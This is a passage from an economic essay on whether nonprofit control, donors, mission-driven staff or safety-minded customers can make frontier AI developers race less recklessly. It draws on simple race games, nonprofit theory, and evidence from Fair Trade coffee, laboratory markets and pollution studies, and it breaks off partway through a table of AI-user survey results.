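Spending more on safety without slowing down also has a limited effect. If all three developers raise the share of computing power they spend on safety research from 5% to 25%, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to about 54%. They respond to the lower danger by racing harder, and put all the remaining 75% of their computing power into research. Gan applies this to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed in September 2026. The accord commits them to safety controls and outside audits but sets no limit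 on speed. In the model, it could make the race somewhat safer, but the developers would have as much reason to hurry as before.

### Two developers and the people outside

None of these race models includes a loss to people outside the race. A simple game can show how such a loss affects developers' choices. Two developers each choose to be careful or fast, and customers pay only for capability. Each developer earns 10 if both make the same choice. If they differ, the fast one earns 16 and the careful one earns 2. Outsiders lose 20 for each fast developer, and the developers bear none of that loss.

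| | A earns | B earns | Outsiders lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both careful | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| A careful, B fast | 2 | 16 | 20 |
| A fast, B careful | 16 | 2 | 20 |
| Both fast | 10 | 10 | 40 |

If B is careful, A earns 16 by being fast and 10 by being careful. If B is fast, A earns 10 by being fast and 2 by being careful. So A earns more by being fast whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both end up fast, and outsiders lose 40. Each developer earns 10, the same as if both had been careful, so a law that forced both to be careful would cost them nothing.

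### A developer that cannot pay out its earnings

Suppose now that A is a nonprofit, so the people who run it can't take its earnings home. Let v be the value that they put on a dollar of A's earnings, which would be 1 for an owner. Let w be the weight they give to a dollar lost by outsiders. If B is fast, A's choices are worth:

- careful: 2v − 20w
- fast: 10v − 40w

A stays careful when 20w is at least 8v, which means w ≥ 0.4v. If B is careful, A compares 10v with 16v − 20w and stays careful when w ≥ 0.3v. The harm B does is the same under both of A's options, so it cancels out, like the catastrophe in the AGI example. The only harm that affects A's decision is the 20 that its own speed would add.

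| Value of a dollar of earnings (v) | Concern needed if the rival is fast (w) | Concern needed if the rival is careful (w) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.015 |

The bottom row uses the 5% from the nursing-home example. A person who puts a weight of 0.1 on strangers' losses would choose to be fast if they owned the company and careful if they directed the nonprofit. This doesn't require any customer to pay more or even notice.

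If w is zero, A is fast for any positive v, since 10v is more than 2v. As in the nursing home, the nondistribution constraint lowers how much concern for other people A needs before acting on it, though it does not create that concern. This is an argument for nonprofit control.

The argument's strength depends on v, which could easily be much higher at an AI developer than at a nursing home. An AI developer can use the money to buy computing power for its next model, and directors who think their mission depends on having a leading model will want that money nearly as much as an owner would, or perhaps more. OpenAI and Anthropic also have shareholders who can take profits in the ordinary way.

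Concern for outsiders can also push a developer towards speed. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* describes a "saviour premium", which arises when a player believes that its own AI would be safer than its rival's. In the AGI example, suppose a player thinks its own AI has a 60% chance of being safe and its rival's only 50%. Going first is then better than waiting by 70 instead of 50, or by 250 if the catastrophe is ten times as bad. Such a player becomes more eager to go first as its fear of the catastrophe grows. The game above doesn't include this effect, because A's speed doesn't change how dangerous B is.

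The game also makes it easier for A to stay careful by treating the harms from the two developers as separate. If one reckless developer is enough to cause a catastrophe, being careful beside a fast rival prevents much less harm. Suppose that outsiders lose 30 when one developer is fast and 40 when both are. A fast rival then causes most of the harm by itself, so A stays careful only if w ≥ 0.8v, whereas w ≥ 0.2v is enough against a careful rival. A developer whose concern lies between those two levels will do whatever its rival does. Two such developers could both be careful or both be fast, much as in the middle range of Fudenberg and Koh's model. But if the rival cares only about money, it will be fast, and a moderately concerned nonprofit will be fast too.

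Even when A stays careful, it earns 2 while B earns 16, which limits what A can spend on its next model. Suppose staying at the frontier costs 5 a year. B can pay this out of its earnings with 11 left over. A is short by 3 every year, so savings of 9 would last three years. After A drops out, outsiders still lose at least 20 a year because of B, as they did when A was there and careful. If a fast newcomer takes A's place, they lose 40. So in this game A's presence protects outsiders only while it keeps out a less careful developer, though a real developer might also do some good by publishing its safety research or pressing for a law.

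Customers could close part of the gap. If enough of them met the condition in the $2 billion example and paid extra for safety, A would earn 6 instead of 2 when competing with a fast rival, which would cover its costs. A would also stay careful with less concern for outsiders, needing w ≥ 0.2v instead of 0.4v. Without such customers, A needs 3 a year from someone else, and frontier developers have had to raise very large sums in practice.

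## Donors, employees and founders as payers for safety

In the two-developer game, a careful developer with a fast rival falls short by 3 a year. Donors could make up the difference instead of customers. Employees could also do so by working for less than a rival would pay them, and founders by giving up profits. All of them would be paying to protect strangers rather than to get a better product, and Hansmann's theory covers payments of that kind.

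### Buying dried milk for strangers

Hansmann explains why the relief charity CARE is a nonprofit by imagining a for-profit company that offers to deliver 100 pounds of dried milk to hungry children in Africa for $10. The buyer will never meet the children, so she cannot easily find out whether the milk arrived. The company's owners could send half of it and keep the difference. Hansmann calls this third-party payment, because one person pays, another receives, and the two have no contact. In his view, a donor to CARE is really buying food for someone else, and has the same reason as the nursing-home family to prefer a seller whose managers cannot take home the savings from cheating.

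He applies similar reasoning to public goods, such as listener-supported radio and heart research. These cost little more to provide to many people than to one, and it is hard to stop people who haven't paid from enjoying them. A listener can hear the programmes but can't tell whether her $50 improved them. Protection from an AI catastrophe is also a public good, and a donor would find it even harder to see what her gift had added.

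If donors can buy safety for non-customers in this way, the sceptical argument holds for a developer's sales but not for its other income. Twenty donors giving $100 million each could cover the $2 billion safety programme in the worked example. Each would face the same condition as a customer, a × q ≥ 0.2, but the developer would need only 20 people, rather than 50 million, who cared that much about strangers. A nonprofit board that raised donors' trust (q) could bring in money even if no customer considered it.

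### What a donor cannot see

Ellman (1982), in *Another Theory of Nonprofit Corporations*, objected to treating donors and customers as one class of patrons. He argued that donors have trouble monitoring their marginal impact, a problem he thinks buyers almost never have. A parent may struggle to judge how good a nursery is, but she can see that her child has a place there, and a man who sends his wife a rose can see that she got it. A donor to CARE may know that it feeds many people without knowing whether her gift fed anyone extra.

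Ellman gives the example of a gift to a university for student financial aid. The students receive the aid, but the university may have moved its own money from financial aid to something else. The same could happen at an AI developer. Suppose it already plans to spend $10 million on safety research, and a donor gives $1 million for that research. The developer can spend her gift as she asked, withdraw $1 million of its own, and buy computing power for its next model. Safety spending would still be $10 million, and her gift would in effect have paid for a slightly stronger model.

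According to Ellman, rules against self-enrichment solve the donor's problem only if:

- she doesn't mind which of the lawful uses her money goes to
- she prefers all the lawful uses to the unlawful ones
- she can check that the managers obey the rules, and make them do so.

He thinks the rules still help many donors who do mind how a charity uses their money. He draws on the economist Estelle James, who pointed out that a business can keep a gift as profit, whereas a nonprofit has to produce something with it. Even if the nonprofit produces the wrong thing, the donor is better off than if it produced nothing.

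This argument is convincing for food aid but much less so for frontier AI. The stated mission of OpenAI's nonprofit included building general-purpose AI, so research on stronger models was a lawful use of a gift. A donor who gives because she fears a catastrophe may think a stronger model is worse than nothing, and she might prefer that the directors had spent her $1 million on themselves.

Enforcement is weak as well. Ellman expects that most donors would not find checking worth the trouble, and the states do little of it for them. Manne (1999), in *Agency Costs and the Oversight of Charitable Organizations*, attributes much of this weakness to strict rules about who may sue. He proposes that nonprofits or their founders hire independent monitors who could take the organisation to court if it departs from its charter. A large donor to an AI developer could make such a monitor a condition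 of the gift. She could also reduce the problem by funding something that would not otherwise exist, or a charity with a single narrow programme. For AI, that might mean a separate institute that does only safety research, but then the frontier developer would get none of the money.

Ellman argues that customers seldom rely on a seller's nonprofit status, since people buy opera tickets for the opera and the singers. This supports sceptics who doubt that customers will pay for safety. But he also defends nonprofits that earn money from one group and spend it on another. New York University's law school, for example, once owned a profitable noodle factory, whose customers didn't need to care about legal education. Hansmann's theory fits this arrangement less well, because it gives managers special duties to customers as well as donors.

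In Ellman's view, a nonprofit developer could sell subscriptions at the market price and spend the surplus on protecting the public, without having to persuade customers that this was worthwhile. But the developer would struggle to earn that surplus, because the careful developer in the game cannot cover its costs.

### Staff who work for less

Hwang and Lund's idea of "purposeful enterprise" is that a sincere purpose partly makes up for missing shareholders. This depends on the staff believing in the purpose and does not require any customer to care about safety.

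A purpose can help managers make hard choices. The clothing company Patagonia, whose stated purpose is to save the planet, found that its growth was damaging the environment. The profit motive did not clearly favor or oppose growth, which brought in revenue but could harm the brand. Guided by its purpose, the company expanded its repair and second-hand business, although it expected to lose sales of new clothes.

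A purpose can also make people work harder and accept less pay. Hwang and Lund cite a study of nearly 500,000 people at 429 firms, which found better financial results where staff saw a clear purpose. That is only a correlation, and it may be easier to believe in the purpose of a firm that is doing well. They also cite a field experiment that gives better evidence of cause and effect, in which call-centre workers raised more money when they had a sense of their work's higher purpose.

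The nondistribution constraint may matter to employees because it assures them that their effort will go to the mission instead of to shareholders. This is another case of contract failure, in which employees accept lower pay to support a mission but cannot check whether their work serves it. OpenAI recruited people from Google and Facebook partly because of its mission, even though those companies paid more.

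An employee who takes a pay cut for a mission is in effect a donor. If a developer had 4,000 employees and each accepted $500,000 a year less than a rival would pay, the savings would cover the whole $2 billion programme. Employees also seem more likely than customers to meet the condition a × q ≥ 0.2, because people who care about the mission are more likely to apply, and employees have a better idea of whether the company keeps its promises.

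Founders can pay too, but it is less obvious why they would need a nonprofit to do it. *Toward an Economic Interpretation of the Nondistribution Constraint* (Valentinov, 2006) explains the form as a way for people to pursue a mission directly, without the profit motive. In the nursery example, a founder whose customers did not care about hidden quality gave up $4,500 by choosing the nonprofit form. If she valued each point of protection for strangers at a little more than $500, she could have kept ownership and still raised quality from 1 to 2. The form would be worth the remaining cost only if it won over donors or staff, or if she wanted to bind her successors. Hwang and Lund cite later work by Hansmann and Steen Thomsen, which suggests that founders hand companies to foundations to bind their successors.

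### Does the purpose restrain what the staff build?

Hwang and Lund's main example of staff defending a mission is the crisis at OpenAI in November 2023. The nonprofit's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Executives told the directors that the board could not have a duty to let the company die. One director, Helen Toner, replied that destroying the company could be consistent with the mission. Within days, 730 of about 770 employees had threatened to leave unless the board resigned and Altman returned. Microsoft offered to hire them, and the board gave way.

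Hwang and Lund think the board acted largely out of wounded pride and the employees were protecting the mission. They may be right about the board, but the episode is poor evidence that staff will hold a developer to safety. The employees wrote in their letter that the board had undermined "our mission and company". OpenAI's structure also allowed employees to receive equity, so many had money at stake in the company's survival. Concern for either the mission or their shares could have led them to sign.

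A better test would be a case in which staff pressed for caution against their own interests. In 2018 more than 450 Amazon employees asked the company to stop selling facial recognition software to the police, and Amazon refused. Hwang and Lund contrast this with OpenAI to argue that employees have less power in a for-profit company. But the outcomes could have differed simply because nearly everyone at OpenAI had threatened to leave, while 450 people were a tiny fraction of Amazon's workforce.

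The founders of Anthropic come closer to passing the test, since they left OpenAI out of concern that it had become too commercial. Their departure did not obviously slow OpenAI, and they started another frontier developer. In the race model by Armstrong and colleagues, adding teams increases the danger, though an unusually careful team might offset that.

A more general problem with relying on purpose is that if a mission makes people work harder for less money, the developer gets more research per dollar and moves faster in a race for capability. An employee who accepts lower pay cannot stop the company from spending the savings on a larger model, and she may not want to if she believes her employer is the safest of the competitors. Most people who join a frontier developer want both to build powerful AI and to make it safe, and a purpose that includes both aims gives little direction when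 they conflict. Hwang and Lund themselves say that a purpose has to be specific to guide decisions.

Employees' financial sacrifice has also become less clear. OpenAI's old structure capped returns, which limited what employees could gain from their equity. The 2025 restructuring removed the cap, so staff with shares now gain from commercial success much as they would at an ordinary technology company.

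### Whether nonprofit managers cheat less

Donors and mission-minded employees both have to trust the people in charge. *Rethinking the contract-failure theory*, published in the *American Business Law Journal* in 2026, disputes that the nonprofit form is a reason for that trust. It concludes that nonprofits are not generally more trustworthy than businesses.

In the nursing-home example, cancelling the second nurse was worth $182,500 to an owner and about $9,000 to a nonprofit director. *Rethinking the contract‐failure theory* argues that the usual inference from these sums, that the director is less likely to cheat, is mistaken, because she chooses between cheating and not cheating, whatever an owner would gain. Cheating also saves her the effort of recruiting the nurse and finding cover when he is ill. Since poor care is both cheaper and easier to provide, managers of both kinds of home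 will provide it. Families can see the price but not the quality, so they will pay only what poor care is worth, and then neither kind of home can afford anything better.

A manager with no scruples and no fear of discovery would cheat as either a director or an owner. But people differ in how much cheating troubles them. Suppose the effort saved is worth $15,000 a year in either job, so that the director gains about $24,000 from cheating and the owner gains $197,500. Someone who considered the guilt and risk as bad as losing $100,000 would cheat as an owner but not as a director. For a good many people, the guilt and risk may outweigh the director's gain but not the owner's.

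Counting effort weakens the case for nonprofits, however, because it cuts the ratio between the two gains from 20 to about 8. The nondistribution constraint does not limit nonmonetary rewards, which may be large at a frontier developer. A nonprofit's director can enjoy the fame of releasing the world's best model as much as an owner can.

*Rethinking the contract‐failure theory* also argues that choosing the nonprofit form is a poor signal of honesty, because it costs an inefficient and untrustworthy provider even less than an honest one. A badly run home that would make only $50,000 a year as a business gives up little by becoming a nonprofit. For the same reason, an AI developer's choice of the nonprofit form is a weaker signal if it comes before the developer has large profits to give up. OpenAI's founders chose the form in 2015, years before they had a product that made money. Keeping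 it once they expected large profits would have been a much stronger signal.

The article makes an exception for giving. A nonprofit must devote part of its resources to its purposes, which makes some of its transactions trustworthy, although consumers usually cannot tell which. Protecting non-customers is a form of giving, so the exception leaves more room for safety paid for by donors than for safety sold to customers. The article also argues that supply-side factors explain why nonprofits exist. This is consistent with people founding, funding and working for them out of conviction, regardless of what customers think.

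Shaviro (1997), in *Assessing the "Contract Failure" Explanation for Nonprofit Organizations and Their Tax-Exempt Status*, judged that Hansmann's account of nonprofits had held up well after nearly twenty years. But Shaviro thought it overlooked the fact that most nonprofits work in fields that seem public-spirited. People drawn to such fields may be more honest than average even before any legal rule applies to them.

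### How much donors and staff could cover

Suppose in the game a fast newcomer would take the careful developer's place if it dropped out. The yearly gift of 3 that keeps the careful developer at the frontier would then spare outsiders a loss of 20, so a donor should give it if a × q is at least 0.15. If no newcomer would appear, the gift would prevent no harm, and a donor who cared only about outsiders would have no reason to give. If the cost of the frontier doubled from 5 to 10, the gift would have to be 8, and a × q would have to be at least 0.4 to justify it. The fast rival could still pay the higher cost out of its earnings of 16.

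Competing now costs far more than donors gave. Elon Musk donated about $45 million to OpenAI and warned from the start that it would need billions. Microsoft's first investment, in 2019, was $1 billion. According to Shaviro's summary, Hansmann recognised that trouble raising capital may lead nonprofits to invest too little in the fields that suit them best. Hwang and Lund therefore think that a pure nonprofit suits businesses with thin margins and modest capital needs, such as schools and hospitals.

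Lower pay would not close the gap either. Take a hypothetical developer that spends $5 billion a year on staff and $30 billion on computing power. If everyone worked for half pay, it would save $2.5 billion, or about 7% of its costs. That would cover the $2 billion safety programme but do little to match a rival that had raised an extra $20 billion. Donors and staff could plausibly fund a large amount of safety research, but not the cost of keeping up with the leading developers, which a developer must do if its influence depends on having a leading model.

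Capital on that scale has to come mainly from investors, who can push a company away from its purpose even when its founders have tried to prevent it. The French food company Danone had a legally recognised social mission, gave long-term shareholders double votes and limited the votes any one shareholder could cast. Hwang and Lund describe how an activist hedge fund with a small stake still campaigned against Danone's chief executive, Emmanuel Faber, who stepped down in 2021.

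A foundation that controls a profitable company can give away some of the profits. The Carlsberg Foundation controls the Danish brewer and spends its dividends on basic research, whether or not beer drinkers value it. The OpenAI Foundation, which has a large stake in OpenAI, could pay for safety work in the same way, on a scale few other donors could match. But its budget would depend on OpenAI's value, so it would have a financial reason to want the company to beat its competitors.

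## Evidence from other markets on paying to spare others harm

Since donors and staff could not cover the cost of staying at the frontier, a careful developer would need some customers to pay extra to protect strangers. To study whether people do this, economists have offered them a harmful and a harmless version of the same product. Other researchers have compared how much companies with different kinds of owners harm outsiders. Their work bears on whether a nonprofit board would make a developer more careful even if no customer noticed.

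### Laboratory markets with a victim

Bartling, Weber and Yao (2015), in *Do Markets Erode Social Responsibility?*, ran a laboratory market in which firms could make a product cheaply and harm third parties, or spend more and harm them less. A buyer who cared only about herself would always choose the cheaper version. In the Swiss sessions, many buyers and firms kept choosing the more expensive one, and buyers paid a premium for it.

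So it is too strong to claim that buyers pay nothing to protect strangers. In the 2013 working paper of the same title, Bartling and Weber report that the behaviour generally persisted when more sellers competed and when consumers had limited information. FORRT's replication database entry, *Do Markets Erode Social Responsibility?*, lists one later attempt to repeat the result, from 2019, which succeeded. The 2019 researchers also found that it made only a slight difference whether the harm was concentrated or diffuse. This is mildly encouraging for AI safety, where the potential harm is about as diffuse as it could be. But spreading a harm more thinly doesn't test the sceptic's worry that concern fails to keep pace as the total harm grows.

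In an experiment published in *Science* in 2013, the economists Armin Falk and Nora Szech had participants choose between saving a real mouse and taking money to let it die. The instructions, which Econlib's *Of Mice and Men* (2013) quotes, told participants that the mouse in their care was young and healthy, with a life expectancy of about two years. Some participants chose alone, while others traded in a market with either one buyer and one seller or many of each. According to *On our reading list market framing and morality* (2013), on the law blog Legal Planet, the experimenters measured the share of people who would give up the mouse's life for 10 euros or less. The abstract, as quoted in Improbable Research's *Experimentally kill a mouse in/for/because of the market* (2013), reports that people were substantially more willing to kill the mouse in both kinds of market than when they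 decided alone. In the larger market, the price of a life also fell sharply.

Falk and Szech concluded that markets erode moral concerns. In *Of Morals, Markets and Mice*, Breyer and Weimann (2013) call this claim unfounded and argue that Falk and Szech's results should be read "in exactly the opposite way".

The result could also occur without anyone's values changing. People in a large market may think that if they refuse a trade, somebody else will make it anyway. *Understanding Markets with Socially Responsible Consumers* (Kaufmann, Andre and Kőszegi, 2024) cites later experiments in which people behaved less morally when someone else would otherwise have brought about the same outcome. An AI customer could reason the same way about a careless developer that has millions of other subscribers.

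### Fair Trade coffee in 26 supermarkets

*Consumer Demand for Fair Trade* (Hainmueller, Hiscox and Sequeira, 2015) studied people buying coffee in 26 New England stores of a large American grocery chain in 2008 and 2009. Unlike participants in a laboratory, who know that researchers are watching them, these people were just doing their shopping. Fair Trade certification guarantees farmers in poor countries a minimum price and a premium on top.

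The first experiment tested the label alone. For four weeks, bins of two popular coffees carried a Fair Trade label. For another four weeks, they carried a label of the same size and colour that showed only the brand name. Half the stores started with one label and half with the other, and prices did not change. Sales of the two coffees together were about 10% higher with the Fair Trade label.

In the second experiment, both coffees carried a Fair Trade label throughout, but for four weeks each store charged a dollar more per pound, with a sign that read "A Fair Price to Support Fair Trade!" The two groups of shoppers reacted very differently:

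| | French Roast | Coffee blend |
|---|---|---|
| Usual price per pound | $11.99 | $10.99 |
| Effect of the Fair Trade label on sales | +8% | +13% |
| Effect of charging $1 more for the labelled coffee | +2% | −30% |

Buyers of the blend seem to have liked Fair Trade as long as it didn't raise the price. Sales of Colombian Supremo, the only other loose coffee at $10.99, rose by almost 16%, so many of them apparently switched to it. Buyers of French Roast accepted the price increase. In the chain's past promotions, a 1% change in the price of a coffee changed its sales by about 4%, so without the message a $1 increase might have reduced French Roast's sales by about a third.

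The French Roast figure is imprecise enough that the data are also consistent with a fall in sales of about 13%. Shoppers may stock up when coffee is cheap, which weakens the comparison with promotions. Still, the experiment is good evidence that some ordinary shoppers will pay about 8% more to help strangers and that others will not. The willing group was not tiny, since French Roast normally sold almost twice as much as the blend.

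People say they would do more than this. Hainmueller and colleagues cite a 2006 survey in which over 75% of American coffee buyers said they would pay at least 50 cents more per pound for Fair Trade. Yet a few years later, Fair Trade had only a little over 3% of the US retail coffee market. Some of the gap may be due to what shops stocked, but the researchers think people also overstate their generosity in surveys. Similarly, Hainmueller and Hiscox (2015) note in *The Socially Conscious Consumer?* that shoppers say they care deeply about fair working conditions, but the market for clothes sold on that basis is small.

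The coffee result doesn't easily translate into a measure of how much shoppers value a stranger's welfare. The farmers' premium was about 20 cents a pound, and the chain had sold Fair Trade coffee at no extra charge before the experiment. A shopper who knew this and thought only about outcomes would have paid the extra dollar only if she valued a dollar for a farmer five times as much as a dollar for herself. That is possible, because the farmers are poor, but it seems more likely that she liked the label and didn't do the calculation. If AI customers are similar, a developer with a good reputation for safety might be able to charge a modest premium without persuading anyone about the size of the risk. But the premium might not grow much even if its safety programme did a hundred times as much good.

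The shoppers also had to trust the label, because they could not tell from the product whether the farmer got a fair price. A group of nonprofits inspects the producers and licenses the label to retailers. The grocery chain did not have to become a nonprofit, just as diamond merchants can rely on an outside institute. So even where buyers will pay to help strangers and need reassurance, the nonprofit may be the certifier instead of the seller.

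### When other buyers undo the good

Suppose a woman buys a second-hand coat to avoid the pollution from making a new one. The supply of second-hand coats is limited, so someone else who would have bought that coat buys a new one instead, and factories make as many coats as before.

Kaufmann and colleagues show that a weaker version of this happens in competitive markets generally. Suppose a buyer gives up 100 pounds of meat a year. The price falls very slightly. Farmers respond by producing less, and other shoppers respond by buying more. If S is how much output falls when the price drops by a dollar, and D is how much more other people buy, then the share of her sacrifice that survives is

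S / (S + D).

If S is three times D, production falls by 75 pounds and other people eat the remaining 25. This holds even though she is only one of millions of customers, because in a market a million times larger, her effect on the price is a million times smaller but a million times as many people respond to it.

Even if every buyer cared about the harm as much as a government acting for the whole public would, each would still buy too much, because she would expect others to undo some of the good she did by holding back.

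The problem can be worse when a product has a clean and a dirty version that are equally good to use. If everybody buys the cheaper one, the two prices end up equal. A caring buyer who switches to the clean version raises its price slightly, and somebody else switches to the dirty one. Total pollution stays the same, so she has no reason to pay more for the clean version, and the market looks as though nobody cared. Kaufmann and colleagues prove that this outcome is always possible in their model. It is the only possible outcome if the clean version is only slightly cleaner, or if its producers can't expand much when the price rises. If the clean version is much cleaner, there can also be an outcome in which it sells at a premium to the people who care most.

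When people can choose how much to buy, responsible consumers may buy more once they can cause less harm by buying used goods, as Kaufmann, Kornemann and Kőszegi point out in *Social Responsibility in Secondary Markets*. Similarly, someone who had avoided AI out of worry might sign up with a developer she thought was safe.

The theory assumes that caring buyers expect their effect to shrink, and that this matters to them. In October 2023, Kaufmann, Andre and Kőszegi surveyed 2,000 American consumers to see whether it was true. One question asked what would happen to the world's fuel consumption if the respondent used 200 gallons a year instead of 400. Others asked about meat, flights, green electricity and second-hand clothes. On average:

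- 54% thought total consumption would change by exactly as much as their own
- 38% thought it would change by less, and most of these thought it would not change at all
- 7% thought it would change by more.

The researchers also asked what people would pay to reduce a harm they caused, such as carbon emissions or low wages. About 86% would pay something if this reduced the total harm in the world. The median for a ton of carbon dioxide was $50. But half of all respondents would pay nothing if their own reduction had no effect on the total, and only 19% would pay the same either way. Nobody actually had to pay, so the dollar amounts are probably too high. The difference between the two answers is more informative, and suggests that many people want to reduce the total harm, not just feel blameless.

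When computing power is scarce, AI services could work like the second-hand coats. Suppose a careful developer can serve only 50 million people and has a waiting list. A worried customer who gets a place takes it from an indifferent person, who signs up with a careless rival, so the rival sells as much as before. If she expected such switching to undo half the good her $40 does in the safety example, she would pay only if a × q were at least 0.4, instead of 0.2.

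A customer's choice could also matter more in the AI market than in Kaufmann and colleagues' model, which describes competitive markets where each unit sold does some harm. Frontier developers have some power over prices, and the danger depends more on what they build next than on the number of subscriptions. A customer who leaves may take away money that would have paid for a more dangerous AI model. Kaufmann and colleagues expect the offset to differ where firms have market power, especially if a firm spends its profits on something harmful. They add that the offset might even reverse if buyers' behaviour affects what a company or a policymaker does later.

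### Government-owned and private plants

Researchers can use regulators' pollution records to test whether owners who don't seek profit do less harm to outsiders. Konisky and Teodoro (2016), in *When Governments Regulate Governments*, compared public and private facilities under two American laws. The Clean Air Act limits pollution that harms people who may have no dealings with the polluter. The Safe Drinking Water Act deals with something close to contract failure, because it protects a utility's own customers, who can't easily check what is in the water.

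Their air data cover about 3,100 power plants and 1,000 hospitals from 2000 to 2011. Their water data cover 4,277 utilities from 2010 to 2013, about 89% of which belong to governments. Konisky and Teodoro adjusted for the type and size of the facility, its past record, and the income and ethnic makeup of the area around it. Government-owned facilities did worse on every measure:

| Measure | Government-owned facilities compared with private ones |
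|---|---|
| Breaking air pollution rules during the year | About 9% more likely |
| Being a "high-priority violator" of those rules | About 20% more likely |
| Unsafe or improperly treated drinking water | 14% more violations |
| Failure to test water or report the results properly | 29% more violations |

The differences in air pollution are small in absolute terms, at about one percentage point each. When Konisky and Teodoro included every kind of facility that reports to the federal government, the differences were in the same direction but no longer statistically significant. Scott Wallsten and Katrina Kosec concluded in an earlier study of drinking water that ownership made little difference, although Konisky and Teodoro think that study's figures broadly agree with their own.

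Their explanation is that a private company can often pass the cost of a new filter on to its customers, while the manager of a city utility has to ask politicians for a higher water rate. They also say regulators are reluctant to fine another part of government, since the public pays the fine. Public power plants and hospitals that broke air pollution rules were about 20% less likely to receive a financial penalty than private ones.

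This is evidence against the idea that removing the profit motive is enough to protect outsiders. It is much weaker evidence about nonprofits. A nonprofit has no taxpayers or elected officials behind it, a regulator can fine it like any other organisation, and it can go bankrupt. Konisky and Teodoro do not separate out nonprofits or cooperatives, which belong to their customers. Their "private" hospitals probably include many nonprofits, because nonprofits outnumber for-profit hospitals by more than two to one in the United States, according to Nonprofit Quarterly's *How Do Nonprofit and For-Profit Hospitals Differ?* (2019). The hospital comparison may therefore be mostly between governments and nonprofits, and if so the nonprofits did better. But it cannot show how nonprofits compare with investor-owned hospitals.

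### Nonprofits, foundations and other owners

There is little evidence on whether nonprofits do less harm to outsiders than for-profit companies, and better evidence on how nonprofit hospitals treat their own patients. Healthcare Dive reports a study of 2,500 urban hospitals from 2004 to 2019, in which nonprofits were more likely than similar for-profit hospitals to provide services that earn little, such as psychiatric care. The gap was 6.2 percentage points. Nonprofit status, or the kind of people it attracts, therefore seems to go along with giving up some profit. But these services benefit patients, and nonprofit hospitals may not make the same sacrifice for their neighbours. Cronin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Environmental Health Investments*, looked at what nonprofit hospitals spent from 2010 to 2021 on protecting their communities from environmental hazards, and describe it as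 a minimal part of the hospitals' community-building expenses.

Foundation-owned companies are a closer match for OpenAI, whose Foundation controls a business with outside shareholders. *Foundation Ownership and Sustainability*, by David Schröder and Steen Thomsen, compared listed foundation-owned companies with others of similar size in the same industry from 2003 to 2020, using ESG ratings, which score a company's environmental, social and governance record. Foundation-owned companies scored higher, especially on the environmental and social parts. IE University's *How Foundation Ownership Drives Sustainable Success* puts the gap at 7.7 to 8.3 percentage points across 28 countries. According to a Copenhagen Business School summary, these companies also did more to cut emissions after the 2015 Paris climate agreement.

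There are three reasons to be cautious. An earlier version of the paper found that foundation-owned companies did better than matched family firms but only "no worse" than matched investor-owned ones, so the result seems to depend on the details of the comparison. ESG ratings also give credit for policies and reporting, which a company can improve without reducing the harm it does. Finally, founders who leave their companies to foundations may have cared more about society to begin with, in which case the legal form would reflect their concern rather than cause it.

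Dyck (2026) studied carbon emissions at 3,769 firms in 35 countries and used AI language models to estimate how much each controlling owner cared about the environment. Compared with firms that had no controlling owner, firms whose controlling owners cared little emitted about 25% more carbon, and firms whose owners cared a lot emitted about the same. Controlled firms did even worse where cutting emissions was expensive. If this carries over to AI, it matters a great deal who controls a developer, but mainly because a bad owner can make things worse. A foundation with good intentions might do no better than ordinary shareholders, particularly when caution is expensive. However, the models' estimates may count some owners' public statements as real concern, which would make caring owners look worse than they are.

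Other studies suggest that some privately owned firms pollute less than listed ones. Roddel (2019), in *Independent, private firms pollute less than public firms, study shows*, describes Sophie Shive and Margaret Forster's finding that independent private firms emitted less carbon than listed firms and firms owned by private equity funds, after adjusting for size and output. Doshi, Dowell and Toffel found that plants with a listed parent company made less progress in cutting toxic emissions than plants with a private one. The nondistribution constraint cannot explain why these private firms were cleaner, because they were free to pay out all their profits. One possible explanation is that they were free from pressure to meet quarterly targets.

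The most relevant evidence for AI may be a comparison of two kinds of pollution. *Are Native Plants Green?* covers all American manufacturing plants from 2010 to 2018 and follows plants as they passed into or out of local ownership. Locally owned plants released fewer toxic chemicals, which mostly harm people nearby. But they emitted more greenhouse gases, which harm everyone in the world a little, and were less likely to report them. Local owners may care about their neighbours, or fear their anger, without caring much about the rest of the world. Catastrophic AI risk is much more like greenhouse gas emissions than like toxic chemical releases.

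### From coffee and carbon to catastrophe

Most of the harms in the buying experiments were visible, certain and small. Participants knew that a particular mouse would die. Coffee shoppers could picture the farmer, and those who trusted the label had no reason to doubt that he gained. An AI customer has no such certainty, because experts disagree about the danger and she can't see whether the safety programme works. In the survey, half of respondents would pay nothing for a reduction they knew to be ineffective. A customer who doubts that a safety programme does anything may still pay something, but she will pay less than someone who is sure.

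The scale of an AI catastrophe could make customers more willing to pay for safety. Low farm prices did not endanger coffee buyers, but a catastrophe could kill an AI customer and her children, and that fear might persuade people who would never pay extra for coffee. The experiments can't rule this out, because none of them put the buyer at risk. A customer's own $40 barely changes the risk, so fear for herself gives her little reason to pay. But many people in the survey did not reason that way about fuel, and they might not about AI.

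Whether customers will fund safety also depends on how the cost is shared. A shop can sell Fair Trade coffee at a premium of a dollar a pound to the people who want it, however few they are. The safety programme in the earlier example costs a fixed $2 billion. If a subscription costs $20 a month, the $40 surcharge raises the yearly price by about 17%. If subscribers behaved like the French Roast buyers, almost all would stay and the programme would be paid for. If they were as sensitive to price as the buyers of the blend, more than half of the 50 million would leave. The remaining 22 million or so would each have to pay about $90, which would drive out more of them.

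Even this overstates the developer's prospects, because the shoppers got the same coffee with or without the label. A developer that spends money and computing power on safety may end up with a weaker model than its rivals. Its customers would then have to pay more for a worse product, which no one in the coffee experiment had to do.

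## What AI buyers say and do about safety

There is little research so far on whether AI buyers would accept a higher price or a weaker model to protect other people. Most existing research is about features that benefit the buyer.

### What users would pay for

*Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (Zou, 2026) reports a survey of 1,999 American adults who had used an AI assistant in the past month. Zou, who works for the company Profound, recruited the respondents through an online panel in June 2026 and weighted the results to match the age and education of AI users.

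Each respondent saw six pairs of hypothetical subscription plans and chose one or neither from each pair. The plans varied at random in their monthly price, whether people reviewed the user's conversations, whether the company trained its models on those conversations, and whether answers contained sponsored content. An extra dollar a month made respondents about one percentage point less likely to choose a plan. A promise that no human would review their chats made them 11.6 points more likely to choose it, so Zou estimates that they valued the promise at about $11 a month.

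| Feature | Value per month | Value per year | Share of choices in which it was the main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
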